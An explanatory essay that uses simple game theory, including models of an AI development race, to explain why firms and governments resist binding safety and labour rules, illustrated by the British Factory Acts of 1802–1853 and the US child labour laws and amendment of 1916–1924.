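# How Industry and Government Resistance Shapes Cooperation on AI Safety and Labour Regulation

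## Why firms and governments resist rules that bind them all

Many rules on safety and working conditions work only if all competitors accept them. A bus company that cuts its drivers' shifts from twelve hours to nine has to hire more drivers, and if the other companies on its routes keep the long shifts, it loses passengers to their cheaper fares. A law that sets nine-hour shifts for every company removes this disadvantage. Such a law is a cooperative arrangement, as is any treaty, contract or shared standard under which rivals accept the same limits. Firms and governments have often resisted these arrangements, from the British textile mills of the early nineteenth century to the artificial intelligence (AI) laws of the 2020s. Resistance here means action to block, weaken, delay or escape an arrangement, and the term is neutral because some of the proposals were bad.

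Why a firm would resist a rule that binds its rivals too is less obvious than it looks. A small invented game helps.

### A game between two firms

Two firms sell the same product, and each decides whether to keep a set of safeguards or skip them. If both keep them, each earns 6. If only one skips them, it undercuts its rival and earns 8, while the rival earns 3. If both skip them, neither gains an advantage, both have accidents and lose customers, and each earns 4. In the table, firm A's earnings come first.

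| | No rule | Fine of 3 for skipping | No rule, A leads the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep safeguards | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| A skips, B keeps | 8, 3 | 5, 3 | 8, 3 |
| A keeps, B skips | 3, 8 | 3, 5 | 3, 8 |
| Both skip | 4, 4 | 1, 1 | 7, 4 |

In the first column, if B keeps its safeguards, A earns 8 by skipping its own and 6 by keeping them. If B skips, A earns 4 by skipping and 3 by keeping. A therefore earns more by skipping whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both skip and earn 4 each, when they could have earned 6 each by keeping their safeguards. A fine of 3 for skipping reverses this. A firm that skips now earns 5 instead of 6 if its rival keeps its safeguards, and 1 instead of 3 if its rival skips too. Any fine above 2 would work, because 2 is the most a firm can gain by skipping. Both firms then earn 6 without paying the fine, so each has good reason to want a penalty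 that applies to itself.

Governments can be in the same position, but no authority above them can fine them. A treaty therefore needs another penalty, such as restrictions on trade with countries that do not join.

The table covers only the firms. Workers, customers and neighbours may gain or lose from the safeguards, and the public sometimes benefits when firms are caught in the same trap. A price war is the standard example. The sellers would all earn more if they could agree to stop, but antitrust law exists partly to prevent such agreements. A common rule is therefore not necessarily good just because an industry would profit from it.

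Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) applied this reasoning to AI in *Racing to the Precipice*, which models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that the project succeeds instead of ending in disaster. Teams also feel some enmity, e, towards one another. At 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When nobody knows how capable any team is, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of µ/(en), or full safety if that figure is 1 or more. With µ and e both at 1, two teams run a 50 per cent risk of disaster and five teams run an 80 per cent risk. Halving the enmity between two teams brings the risk to zero. If enmity stays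 at 1 but the two teams know each other's capability, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. The model is crude, as it assumes a single race with one winner, in which safety always reduces speed.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) brought the argument closer to ordinary companies. All three worked at OpenAI, which was competing in the race they described. They set out a general version of the two-firm game in which p is the probability that a firm assigns to its rival's cooperating. With the figures above, keeping the safeguards is worth 6p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + 3p, and skipping them is worth 8p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 4p. Skipping is worth more at every value of p, and the gain from it, 1 + p, grows as a firm becomes surer that its rival will cooperate. Askell and her colleagues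 counted trust among the factors that help cooperation, but with these payoffs trust alone gives a firm no reason to keep its safeguards.

Askell and colleagues also asked why drug companies, for whom speed to market matters a great deal, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer was that regulation, liability and market pressure already penalise those companies for their failures. Industries sometimes try to penalise failures themselves. Askell and colleagues compared the US chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspections of nuclear plants have a better reputation. This may be because the nuclear scheme is backed by a government regulator that can monitor it and impose real sanctions.

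### Four motives for resistance

Suppose instead that firm A leads the market and would earn 7 when both firms skip their safeguards, perhaps because its name is better known, while B would still earn 4. Under a rule that makes both keep their safeguards, each would earn 6. B wants the rule and A opposes it, although together they would earn 12 with it and 11 without. Askell and colleagues observe that cooperation becomes more likely here if the players can redistribute the gain. B could pay A 1.5 for its consent, which would leave A with 7.5 and B with 4.5. In politics, the compensation might be a long deadline or an exemption.

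A resists the rule to protect its competitive advantage. It can afford the safeguards, but it would lose its lead over B. In the first version of the game, the rule leaves both firms better off, so objecting to the cost makes sense only if the safeguards are more expensive than the table shows. If they were so expensive that each firm earned 3.5 when both kept them, both would prefer the 4 they get by skipping them, and the whole industry would oppose the rule.

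Firms also resist binding rules because they want to keep control, a motive the table leaves out. A firm may be willing to keep the safeguards but still refuse to let an outsider define them, inspect the plant or tighten the terms next year. Governments have this motive too, especially where a treaty depends on verification (inspections or other checks on compliance), because a state that intends to comply may still not want foreign inspectors in its laboratories.

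Resistance can also come from sincere doubt, which people with nothing at stake can share. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues against special laws for AI. He says legislators have reacted to new technology with alarm since the printing press, and must guess how it will develop, which nobody can foresee. Rules based on those guesses then stay in force, because agencies find their own rules slow and legally risky to revise, and the best-organised companies shape the text. He argues that the law of fraud, contract and negligence already applies to AI, and that judges can extend it case by case.

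Askell and colleagues doubted that payment after the event is enough, because the harm may be spread thinly across many people, exceed what any company or insurer can pay, or be irreversible. They nonetheless shared some of Dickinson's worry, since they thought AI was hard to regulate well and warned that poor regulation can increase risk. His argument is most persuasive for harms that a court can measure and a defendant can afford to pay for, and least persuasive for catastrophes.

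In practice the motives mix, and a firm worried about its margins has an incentive to argue that the science is bad. Its response to a change in terms is better evidence of its motive than its statements to a legislature. An objection that fades once the government offers a subsidy was probably about cost. If a firm already follows the proposed standard voluntarily and opposes only inspection, its objection is more likely about control.

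### Who organises, and who gains

Suppose a rule would cost five manufacturers 10 million a year each and save fifty million customers 2 a year each. The customers would gain 100 million in total, twice what the manufacturers would lose. Yet a manufacturer may save 10 million by spending 1 million on lobbying against the rule, while hardly any customer will give up an afternoon to campaign for a saving of 2, especially when customers who don't campaign would save just as much if the rule passed.

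*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) argues that members of a large group will not voluntarily work for a goal they all share unless someone compels them or rewards each of them separately. Small groups often manage without either. Business is well placed to organise because it divides into industries of a few firms each. Of 421 trade associations in American metal products, 153 had fewer than twenty members. The large groups that do lobby tend to have organised for another purpose. The American Medical Association, for example, gave doctors journals and help against malpractice suits, and its political power was a by-product.

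The political scientist David Truman was more optimistic than Olson. He thought that politicians respect even unorganised groups, because such groups will organise if anyone seriously injures them. Olson replied that this is very hard to test, since one can always explain a group's silence by supposing that the injury was slight. The dispute continues. Resilience's *The logic of collective action* (2013) discusses a book by Gunnar Trumbull, a Harvard business professor, who argues that diffuse interests can wield real political power. Olson also limited his own claim, noting that business as a whole has the usual weaknesses of a large group and had failed to stop the growth of social welfare laws and progressive taxation. On his theory, an industry should do best in narrow fights over a tariff or a tax loophole, and less well once the whole country takes sides.

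Olson's logic explains how an industry fends off a rule. Stigler (1971) argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries seek regulation and usually get it written for their own benefit. Most of all, they want barriers against new competitors. A legislator who refuses favours to ten industries makes ten determined enemies, while the voters who benefit from each refusal barely notice. Stigler's best illustration is state weight limits on trucks. In the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways, Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only half that if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, weight limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where railway hauls were long enough for trucks to pose little threat, and where the roads were good. Those three factors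 accounted for about half the variation in the limits on four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Stigler admitted that the results of a second test, on occupational licensing, were not robust.

This is usually called regulatory capture, meaning that regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler's article never used the phrase. A retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses, which seems fair. Stigler allowed for burdensome rules but treated them as exceptions. Safety and labour rules that an industry spends years fighting fit his general thesis badly when they are adopted. They may fit it better a decade later, when the industry has adapted to the regulator.

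A firm can also profit from a rule that costs it money. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, showed that a dominant firm gains whenever the rule raises the price it can charge by more than it raises its own average cost. Suppose compliance costs the large firm 1 per unit and its small rivals 4. If the rivals cut output and the price rises by 2, the large firm makes 1 more on every unit. It does not have to drive anyone out of business or sell at a loss first, as it would in a price war. Higher wages can raise rivals' costs just as product standards can. Salop and Scheffman (1986), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, cite the Pennington case, in which a large coal producer allegedly induced the miners' union to drive up wages. Smaller, more labour-intensive mines would have been hit hardest. Some British mill owners likewise gained from limits on working hours.

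In Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman notes that proving a new drug safe and effective is far easier for a large company than for a small innovator, even if the requirement is worth having on balance. Yandle (1983), in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, explained how such rules win political support. Baptists support laws that close bars on Sunday because they object to drinking, and bootleggers support them because they can sell more alcohol when the bars are closed. Yandle had reviewed regulations for the US government and had expected industry to welcome his efforts to cut costly ones, but some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed.

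### Floors and ceilings

Firms also care about which government makes the rule. In the two-firm game, a state law that binds only one firm leaves that firm earning 3 while its rival across the border earns 8. The bound firm may well ask for a national law it would otherwise have opposed. Much then depends on preemption, in which a higher government's laws override those of a lower one.

Suppose a national law limits a factory's emissions to 10 units. If the limit is a floor, a state may require 5 but may not permit 15. If it is a ceiling, the state may not require 5. Glicksman and Levy (2007), in *A Collective Action Perspective on Ceiling Preemption By Federal Environmental Regulation*, add that a ceiling can leave states free to be laxer, and that a national law that takes over the whole field is both a floor and a ceiling. The US Clean Air Act is a floor, and California and Connecticut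 have set stricter air quality standards than the federal ones (Center for Progressive Reform, *CPR Scholar Authors Discuss Their New Books on Federal Preemption*).

Manufacturers reasonably argue that a ceiling lets them plan around one rule and avoid redesigning a product for every state. In *Asymmetrical Regulation*, Buzbee (2007) objects at length that a ceiling puts the whole decision in one institution at one time. If that institution has poor information, or the industry has captured it, no state legislature or court remains to correct the mistake, and the rule can stay fixed as the facts change. A ceiling also suits the small, well-organised groups that Olson described, because they then have to persuade only one legislature instead of fifty. American politicians and companies are now having this argument over AI.

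### Judging whether resistance succeeded

Resistance can succeed in the text that legislators or diplomats adopt, in the enforcement of that text, or in its effect on the danger or hardship behind it. It can fail in one of these and succeed in another. Suppose that in the game the law passes with its fine of 3 intact, but inspectors catch only half of the firms that skip. The fine then costs an offender 1.5 on average, so a firm that skips while its rival complies earns 6.5, more than the 6 it would earn by complying. The temptation disappears only when inspectors catch more than two offenders in three. A company that failed to block the law can therefore still weaken its enforcement by keeping the inspectorate short of money or tying it up in court.

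The complying firm is hurt most. It earns 3, and would earn only 2.5 if it broke the law too. With no law, it would have earned 4, so weak enforcement can lead a rule's natural supporters to oppose it.

Effect is the hardest of the three to judge. American cars had to carry catalytic converters, which cut emissions only with unleaded petrol. Unleaded cost more, and Yandle describes drivers who ruined their converters by filling up with leaded. A rule can also get credit for a change that could have happened without it. Fuel economy standards forced American carmakers to make small cars, but Yandle thought these would probably have sold anyway if the government had let the price of petrol rise.

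## Working hours in British textile mills, 1802–1853

Between 1802 and 1853, British mill owners and their government fought over who could work in a textile mill and for how long. Parliament passed a series of Factory Acts in those years that limited both. In the 1820s, a typical Manchester mill ran from six in the morning until eight at night. Sir Robert Peel, a mill owner and the father of the later prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that children of seven often worked thirteen or fourteen hours a day.

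Competition between mills kept working hours long. *A History of Factory Legislation* (Hutchins and Harrison, 1911) quotes the Leeds doctor Charles Turner Thackrah, who described the process in 1831. A manufacturer with a large order asked his workers to come back from dinner five minutes early. Other mills copied him, and the five minutes grew to ten. The mills that gained the time sold their goods for less, so the rest had to follow, until "no individual master can, without loss, liberate his people at an earlier period". This is the two-firm game with hundreds of players, and Thackrah thought only a law could end the practice.

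### Laws without inspectors

Peel got the first Act through Parliament in 1802 with almost no opposition. He admitted that his own mills were badly run and that he had no time to put them right. The Act limited apprentices, mostly pauper children whom parishes had sent to the mills, to twelve hours a day and phased out their night work. Local magistrates were supposed to appoint two visitors to inspect the mills. Some magistrates did so, but many did nothing, and in some districts nobody seems to have heard of the Act. Steam power then made the Act largely irrelevant, because mills no longer had to stand beside remote rivers. In the towns, owners could hire children who lived with their parents, and the limit on hours did not apply to them.

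Robert Owen, who ran the New Lanark mills in Scotland, proposed a much stronger law in 1815. He wanted to bar children under ten from every textile mill, limit everyone under eighteen to ten and a half hours a day, and pay qualified inspectors. A meeting of manufacturers in Glasgow cheered his call to abolish the tax on raw cotton but rejected the shorter hours. His opponents in Parliament delayed the bill, and committees spent two sessions examining whether working fourteen hours in a hot room harmed children. Opponents also argued that regulation would drive the trade abroad and leave the workers with nothing. The Act passed in 1819 covered only cotton mills, set the minimum age at nine, allowed twelve hours a day for those under sixteen, and left enforcement to the magistrates.

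By 1825 there had been only two prosecutions. Outsiders had no right to enter a mill, so the evidence had to come from workers. An informer could collect half of a fine of £10 to £20, but would probably lose his job and be unable to find another in the district. Many adult spinners had another reason to keep quiet, because they hired and paid the children who mended their broken threads. In seventy Lancashire mills for which the government had figures in 1833, about half of the workers under eighteen were employed by other workers.

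### The Act of 1833

In 1830 Richard Oastler, a Tory who managed an estate in Yorkshire, began a series of newspaper letters that compared the county's mill children to slaves. Workers in the textile towns formed Short Time Committees to campaign for a ten-hour day, and their ally in Parliament, Michael Sadler, chaired an inquiry that collected harrowing evidence. Manufacturers called the inquiry one-sided and demanded another. Their complaint had some basis. *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (Nardinelli, 1980) cites an account of how Sadler's witnesses were selected and coached. The government sent commissioners to the mills, where workers refused to give them evidence because they thought the new inquiry was a delaying tactic. The commissioners surprised most people by recommending a law.

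The 1833 Act covered all the main textile industries. It barred children under nine from the mills and, after a three-year phase-in, limited those under thirteen to nine hours a day and forty-eight a week, with two hours of school a day. Those aged thirteen to seventeen could work twelve hours a day and sixty-nine a week, but not at night. The Act did not limit adults' hours. Silk mills, which depended on children more than any other branch of textiles, were exempt from most of the rules on child labour.

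The Act's main innovation was to create four paid inspectors, who could enter any working mill, question anyone in it and issue binding regulations. Manufacturers had suggested the idea. The commissioners remarked that its keenest supporters wanted to bring other mills down to the hours they already kept themselves. The Short Time campaigners hated the Act. They expected the inspectors to serve the owners, and they saw that a mill could keep its adults at work for sixteen hours by employing two sets of children in turn.

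Enforcement began only after 1835, and proving children's ages was an immediate problem because England did not require parents to register births until 1837. A child needed a surgeon's certificate, but dentists and cow-doctors were willing to sign one. A boy in Glasgow made a living by getting certificates from one doctor after another and selling them. Leonard Horner, the inspector for Manchester, believed that at least half of the children certified as thirteen were twelve or younger. The Act had also dropped an earlier rule that stopped mill owners from judging factory cases. Horner knew of one owner who had tried his own sons, and in every such case the magistrate imposed the lowest fine the law allowed.

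### Which mills gained

Marvel (1977) argued in *Factory Regulation* that the owners of large steam-powered mills gained from the 1833 rules because the rules hurt their water-powered rivals. This is an early case of what Salop and Scheffman later called raising rivals' costs. A water mill stopped when the river ran low, and its owner made up the lost time with longer days and night work when the water returned. A steam mill could keep regular hours all year. Woollen manufacturers had told Parliament in 1831 that fixed hours would ruin mills that ran on water.

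Water mills also employed a higher proportion of children than steam mills. Figures from individual districts and mills suggest that the proportion was 50 to 200 per cent higher in 1835. Using the low end of that range, Nardinelli estimated that children made up 21 per cent of the workforce in water mills and 14 per cent in steam mills. Any limit on children's hours would therefore have cost a water mill more. If water mills had then produced less, steam mills could have sold their cloth at a higher price.

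Some of the political record fits this account. In 1831 the larger manufacturers apparently got Parliament to require any owner caught running his mill at night to prove that he had employed nobody under age. Two years later they pressed for inspectors. By 1837 four of the mills that the economist Nassau Senior visited around Manchester had dismissed all their workers under thirteen, and three of the four were among the largest in the trade.

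But a law written purely out of concern for children would also have hit the water mills hardest. *The Industrial Revolution*, an economic history, says that small mills and water mills were the worst in every respect and that by 1833 they were already dying out. Large owners therefore had less to gain from driving them out. Some water mills also adapted to the Act without difficulty. Finlay and Company's mill at Deanston in Scotland, which had 800 workers and a water supply equal to 300 horsepower, put its younger children on shifts as soon as the Act took effect. The partner in charge was enthusiastic about shorter hours.

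The large owners whom Senior met did not act as if they had gained from the Act, either. Nearly all accepted the eight hours a day that it in effect allowed younger children, but they objected to the time-books, the school certificates and the fines. One was preparing to move to the Tyrol if the inspectors' assistants gained free entry to his mill. These owners seem to have resisted more over control than cost. Marvel's argument explains why some owners wanted their neighbours inspected, but it explains much less of the pressure for shorter hours, which came mainly from people who owned no mills and which most large owners opposed.

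### Senior's last hour

Senior, a former professor of political economy at Oxford, went to Manchester in 1837 to study how the 1833 Act was working and what further limits would do. He concluded that a ten-hour law would ruin the cotton trade. He started from the correct observation that cotton mills had about four times as much money tied up in buildings and machinery as in materials and wages, and that idle machinery earns nothing. One mill owner told him that a worker who left the mill idled £100 worth of capital, compared with eighteen pence for a labourer who put down his spade.

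In *Letters on the Factory Act*, Senior imagined a mill with £100,000 of capital, £80,000 of it in buildings and machinery and £20,000 for materials and wages. The owner recovered the £20,000 from sales and spent it again about every two months. On the most sensible reading, he spent about £100,000 a year on materials and wages and sold goods worth £115,000. After £5,000 for wear and tear, his profit was £10,000, or 10 per cent.

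The law allowed an average of eleven and a half hours a day, or twenty-three half-hours, so Senior credited each half-hour with £5,000 of sales. The first twenty paid back the £100,000, the next covered wear and tear, and the last two produced all the profit. He concluded that closing the mill an hour earlier would eliminate the profit, and that closing it an hour and a half earlier would also leave the owner unable to afford to replace his machines.

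The mistake is to overlook that a mill running an hour less also uses less cotton and coal. It pays less in wages too, since by Senior's own account almost all mill workers earned piece rates, so costs fall along with sales. The table applies this to his mill. Senior did not separate wages from materials, so the last column, in which workers keep their full daily pay, assumes that materials cost £60,000 and wages £40,000.

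| Pounds a year | 11½ hours | 10½ hours, as Senior reckoned | 10½ hours, materials and wages both fall | 10½ hours, only materials fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 115,000 | 105,000 | 105,000 | 105,000 |
| Materials and wages | 100,000 | 100,000 | 91,300 | 94,800 |
| Wear and tear | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Net profit | 10,000 | 0 | 8,700 | 5,200 |

Cutting an hour from the working day would cost the owner about an eighth of his profit if wages fell with output, and about half if they did not. Even with wages unchanged, it would wipe out the profit only in a mill that used no materials. Senior did not reduce spending on materials and wages when he considered a shorter day, but he did increase it for a longer one. To work out the gains from a thirteen-hour day, he added £2,600 to the £20,000 for materials and wages, a rise of 13 per cent that matched the increase in hours.

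In *Senior's 'last hour'*, DeLong calls the argument an analytical blunder, and newspapers noticed it at the time. After the MP Thomas Milner Gibson used the calculation in the Commons in 1844, critics pointed out that Senior had counted the cost of cotton the mill would no longer spin. He had also assumed that tired people produce as much in their twelfth hour as in their first. Owen had told Peel's committee two decades earlier that his workers wasted less time and broke fewer threads after he cut their day to ten and three-quarter hours. He expected his yarn soon to cost no more than before.

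Senior could have made a better argument. Shorter hours spread the cost of the machinery over less cloth, and the industry sold three-quarters of its output abroad, where rival mills worked thirteen hours or more. Spinners of fine yarn estimated that a ten-hour day would raise their prices by 16 per cent. Even Horner, who disputed much of what the owners had told Senior, agreed that a ten-hour day would be disastrous and that the workers would suffer first.

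### The Ten Hours Act

Parliament would not limit the hours of men, whom it considered free to make their own bargains. The Short Time Committees therefore asked for a ten-hour limit for everyone under eighteen or twenty-one, expecting that mills could not run without their young workers. One of the 1833 commissioners complained that no witness who supported the ten-hour bill had given him a humanitarian reason for it, and a workers' meeting in Leeds had said openly that shorter hours would create jobs for unemployed men. Opponents could easily use these motives against the bill, though they had no bearing on how long children worked. When the 1833 Act limited young children's hours but not adults', the committees turned to women's hours.

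Few mill workers could vote, so the committees relied on sympathetic MPs. The most important was Lord Ashley, later the Earl of Shaftesbury, a Tory aristocrat. Many other landowning MPs helped him for mixed reasons. Manufacturers attacking the Corn Laws, the tariffs that kept grain prices and farm rents high, pointed to the misery of farm labourers, and landowners responded by pointing to the misery of mill children. This rivalry brought Ashley votes, but many Tories who had backed factory reform in opposition lost interest after they took office in 1841. In March 1844 the Commons voted by a majority of nine for what amounted to a ten-hour day, then reversed itself when Sir Robert Peel, the prime minister, and his home secretary refused to give way.

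The Act passed in 1844 limited women to the same twelve hours as young people. Much of the rest of the Act came from the inspectors, whose reports had described women working from five in the morning until half past eight at night and girls whose clothes had caught in unfenced machinery. The Act required owners to fence machinery, give women and young people their meals at the same time, and employ children under thirteen for only part of the day. It also barred mill owners from the bench again, but lowered the minimum age to eight.

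John Fielden, a Radical MP and mill owner, took over the ten-hour bill in 1846 and lost, but won in 1847 with a majority of 63 on the final vote. Between the two attempts, Peel's government fell after the repeal of the Corn Laws split his party, and the cotton trade collapsed. In March 1847 only 92 of Manchester's 179 mills were working full time. *The Times* noted that nobody could now claim the country needed the last two hours of work when owners could not keep their mills busy for ten. The slump probably did more than any speech to weaken the opposition that year. Because the committees had kept a bill before Parliament through fourteen years of defeats, one was ready when the owners' best argument failed.

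### Relay shifts

The limit for women and young people fell to eleven hours a day in 1847 and to ten in May 1848. Some manufacturers tried to stop the cut to ten hours and produced petitions from workers, several of whom later said they had signed under threat of dismissal. Horner had 10,270 men asked for their views, and 70 per cent wanted the ten-hour day even if it meant lower wages.

Other owners used relay shifts to get round the Act. It limited women and young people to ten hours of work, but those hours could fall anywhere between 5.30 in the morning and 8.30 at night, and men had no limit. An owner could keep his engine and his men going for thirteen hours or more by sending the women and young people out at different times and calling them back later. In 1849 Horner counted 114 mills in his district that did this. A girl might work only ten hours but spend her whole day in or near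 the mill, and some workers lived two miles away, too far to go home between shifts. Inspectors could not tell whether someone at a machine in the evening had worked ten hours or thirteen, and the manager of a large Manchester mill told Horner that with relays he could defy twenty inspectors.

The owners also petitioned the home secretary, who in August 1848 advised the inspectors not to prosecute relays unless they had reason to suspect actual overwork. The English inspectors replied that he had no power to suspend the law and kept prosecuting, while their Scottish colleague sided with him. Magistrates also disagreed with one another, so the same shifts could be legal in one parish and illegal in the next. Owners who kept to ten hours complained that they could not compete. They were like the firm in the game that keeps its safeguards while its rival skips them.

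Horner took a test case, Ryder v. Mills, to the Court of Exchequer. Under the 1844 Act, the hours of women and young people counted from when the first child or young person started work in the morning. The inspectors took this to require a single continuous shift for all these workers. In 1850 the court ruled that the wording was not strict enough to forbid relays, although it strongly suspected that Parliament had meant to forbid them.

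Ashley went back to Parliament, and the government offered a compromise. Women and young people could work only between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. or 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., with an hour and a half for meals, and had to stop at 2 p.m. on Saturdays. Relays became pointless because none of these workers could be in the mill outside the twelve hours. In exchange, the working week rose from fifty-eight hours to sixty. Ashley accepted, and most of the committees' delegates reluctantly agreed, but Oastler did not. The 1850 Act left out children under thirteen, so owners could still use them early and late to help the men. An Act of 1853 gave these children the same fixed day.

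The owners had gained two working hours a week but could no longer use relays to evade the legal limit. They would probably have kept relays if the inspectors had followed the home secretary's advice, since few workers could have afforded to bring a case against the practice themselves.

### After the ten-hour day

The legal week for young people had fallen from sixty-nine hours to sixty, an average cut of an hour and a half a day. By Senior's calculation, that cut should have left owners unable to replace their machines, but with his error corrected, his hypothetical mill would still have made a profit of about 8 per cent. The industry grew through the 1850s. John Roebuck, one of the MPs who had fought hardest against limits on women's hours, retracted his opposition in 1860 and supported a bill to regulate bleaching and dye works. Sidney Webb, in a preface to Hutchins and Harrison's history,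 judged that the Lancashire cotton mill still led the world in technical efficiency in 1910.

Senior predicted a collapse, as plastics manufacturers would in the 1970s, and the record shows that none occurred. It does not prove that the shorter day cost nothing, because trade was recovering from a severe slump when the Acts took hold, and machinery was improving. Profits are especially hard to trace because, as Senior admitted, hardly any manufacturer could say accurately what his own were.

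The effect on child labour is less clear. Figures from the economic historian Carolyn Tuttle, drawn from the inspectors' returns, show that the share of mill workers under thirteen fell from 13.4 per cent in 1835 to 4.7 per cent in 1838, just as enforcement began. Nardinelli nonetheless attributed the long decline more to technology. Fines were small and inspection was loose, so the Acts worked like a light tax on employing children. Meanwhile, steam was replacing water power, and mills were adopting the self-acting mule, a spinning machine that needed less human help. Children had also been a much larger part of the workforce before any Factory Act existed, making up two-thirds of the workers on powered machines in a 1788 survey of 143 water mills.

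Technology is a poor explanation for the sudden drop in child labour after 1835. Nardinelli estimated that switching from water to steam would have cut a mill's share of children by a third, but the actual fall was almost two-thirds in three years. If Horner was right about how many twelve-year-olds had certificates saying they were thirteen, some of the recorded fall must have been false. Historians also disagree about when the longer decline began. *Child labour and industrialization* (You, 2025) contrasts Nardinelli, who used parliamentary inquiries and found a decline from the start of the century, with Jane Humphries, who used working-class autobiographies and found that child labour intensified during the Industrial Revolution.

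The share of under-thirteens rose again, to 8.8 per cent in 1867 and 10.4 per cent in 1869, while the Acts were in full force. By then these children could legally work only half the day and had to attend school for part of the rest. A mill needed two of them to fill one full-time place, so the number of children could rise without their total hours increasing.

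## Child labour in the United States, 1916–1941

The British Factory Acts applied nationwide, but in the United States each state wrote its own factory laws, and a state that barred children from its mills risked losing business to states that did not. Reformers therefore turned to Congress. Their first national bill came in 1906, but the Supreme Court did not uphold a national child labour law until 1941.

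### Good states and bad states

*History of child labor in the United States* (Schuman, 2017) gives typical textile wages for the period as $6 or $7 a week for a man and $2 for a child. A mill that replaced fifty children with fifty men would have paid at least $200 a week more in wages, though higher output from the men could have offset this. A competitor in a state without a child labour ban could keep employing children and sell its cloth for less.

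Senator Albert Beveridge of Indiana, who introduced the 1906 bill, told Congress that a strict law put an employer "at a disadvantage to the business man in the bad state". Ohio, for example, barred boys under sixteen from its glassworks, but neighbouring Pennsylvania and West Virginia did not. This gave Ohio firms a reason to break the law and the state a reason not to enforce it. In 1910, 18 per cent of American children aged ten to fifteen had jobs, the same share as twenty years earlier.

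The southern cotton states had the weakest laws. Georgia had no minimum age and relied on voluntary agreements among mill owners. In 1905 reformers in North Carolina tried to raise the minimum age from twelve to fourteen for girls and for children who could not read, but their bill received no votes. Three-quarters of the state's spinners were under fourteen, and the president of the manufacturers' association said that every mill would close if the bill passed.

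Many employers elsewhere could have managed without children. In a 1906 survey, 63 per cent of employers thought children were of no value to their industry. A Connecticut manufacturer who had dismissed 400 children reported that higher output and fewer accidents more than covered the extra wages. Owners still generally opposed regulation. One in Raleigh, North Carolina, hoped that mills would avoid hiring children under twelve or thirteen, but called legislation "bad policy". He objected to losing control, while the owners who threatened to close were worried about cost.

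Southern owners also said the campaign was a northern plot against their industry. Northern mills and unions did stand to gain if southern labour became more expensive, much as the owners of British steam mills may have gained from rules that hurt water mills. But other northerners owned southern mills, and Schuman cites a study of Alabama in which northern-owned mills employed twice as many children as the others.

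### Two federal laws

Congress had no general power over factories, but the Constitution allowed it to regulate commerce between the states. Beveridge's bill would have used that power to stop goods from factories that employed children from crossing state lines, without regulating the factories directly. Many people who disliked child labour thought this was a trick. Woodrow Wilson wrote in 1908 that if the commerce power covered labour in mills, it could be made "to embrace every particular of industrial organization".

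The National Child Labor Committee, the main reform group, began in 1904 by seeking better state laws. It later backed a federal bill, which passed the House in February 1915 by 233 votes to 43. David Clark, who edited a textile trade paper in North Carolina, organised a committee of southern cotton manufacturers against it. Only the delegations of North Carolina, South Carolina, Georgia and Mississippi opposed the bill, but a North Carolina senator blocked a Senate vote with a procedural objection.

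Edward Keating and Robert Owen reintroduced the bill in 1916, an election year, and the House passed it by 343 to 46. Wilson, now president, still had doubts. A friend on the National Child Labor Committee warned him that the Republicans would support the bill and take the credit, so Wilson told Democratic senators to pass it. The Senate passed it by 52 to 12. Ten of the opponents were southern Democrats, and the other two were Republicans from Pennsylvania, which had more working children than all the southern states combined.

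The Keating–Owen Act barred goods from interstate commerce if they came from a factory that employed children under fourteen or a mine that employed children under sixteen. It also set an eight-hour day and banned night work for the younger teenagers in factories. About 150,000 children worked in businesses the Act covered. Another 1,850,000 worked in fields, in the streets or at home, where it did not apply.

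After they lost in Congress, Clark and the southern mill owners organised a lawsuit. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, the plaintiff was Roland Dagenhart, whose sons worked in a North Carolina mill. Having a father as plaintiff let the owners present their case as a defence of the family. The district judge agreed that the Act was unconstitutional, partly on the grounds that a father had a natural right to his children's labour.

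In June 1918 the Supreme Court upheld that result in Hammer v. Dagenhart by five votes to four. Justice William Day wrote for the majority that Congress could ban harmful things such as lottery tickets and impure food from interstate trade, but that cloth made by children was harmless in itself. He also rejected the argument from competition, reasoning that some states would always have economic advantages over others and that the commerce clause gave Congress no general authority to even them out. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, arguing that Congress could regulate anything that crossed a state line, regardless of the effect on a state's internal affairs.

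Congress tried again in 1919 with a tax of 10 per cent on the yearly net profits of any mine or factory that employed children below the same ages. A mill that made $50,000 would owe $5,000 even if it had knowingly employed only one child for one day. In 1922 Chief Justice William Howard Taft pointed to this feature when he ruled that the tax was a penalty. Like the fine in the two-firm game, it was set high enough to change what employers did, and the Court struck it down for that reason. The encyclopedia article *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture Co* notes that the Court had consistently upheld earlier taxes with social purposes. Only one justice dissented, however, and even Holmes joined the majority.

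### The amendment of 1924

Within two days of the tax ruling, supporters of a national law were proposing to amend the Constitution. Twenty-five organisations, mostly unions and national women's groups, formed a committee to draft the amendment. The amendment would have let Congress "limit, regulate, and prohibit the labor of persons under eighteen years of age".

Bowes explains in *Every Citizen a Sentinel! Every Home a Sentry Box!* why the drafters chose these words. They set the age at eighteen so that Congress could protect seventeen-year-olds in dangerous industries. They wrote "labor" instead of "employment" because they feared that parents would describe work on farms and in tenements as chores. Each choice closed a loophole, but together they gave Congress power over almost any work a teenager might do.

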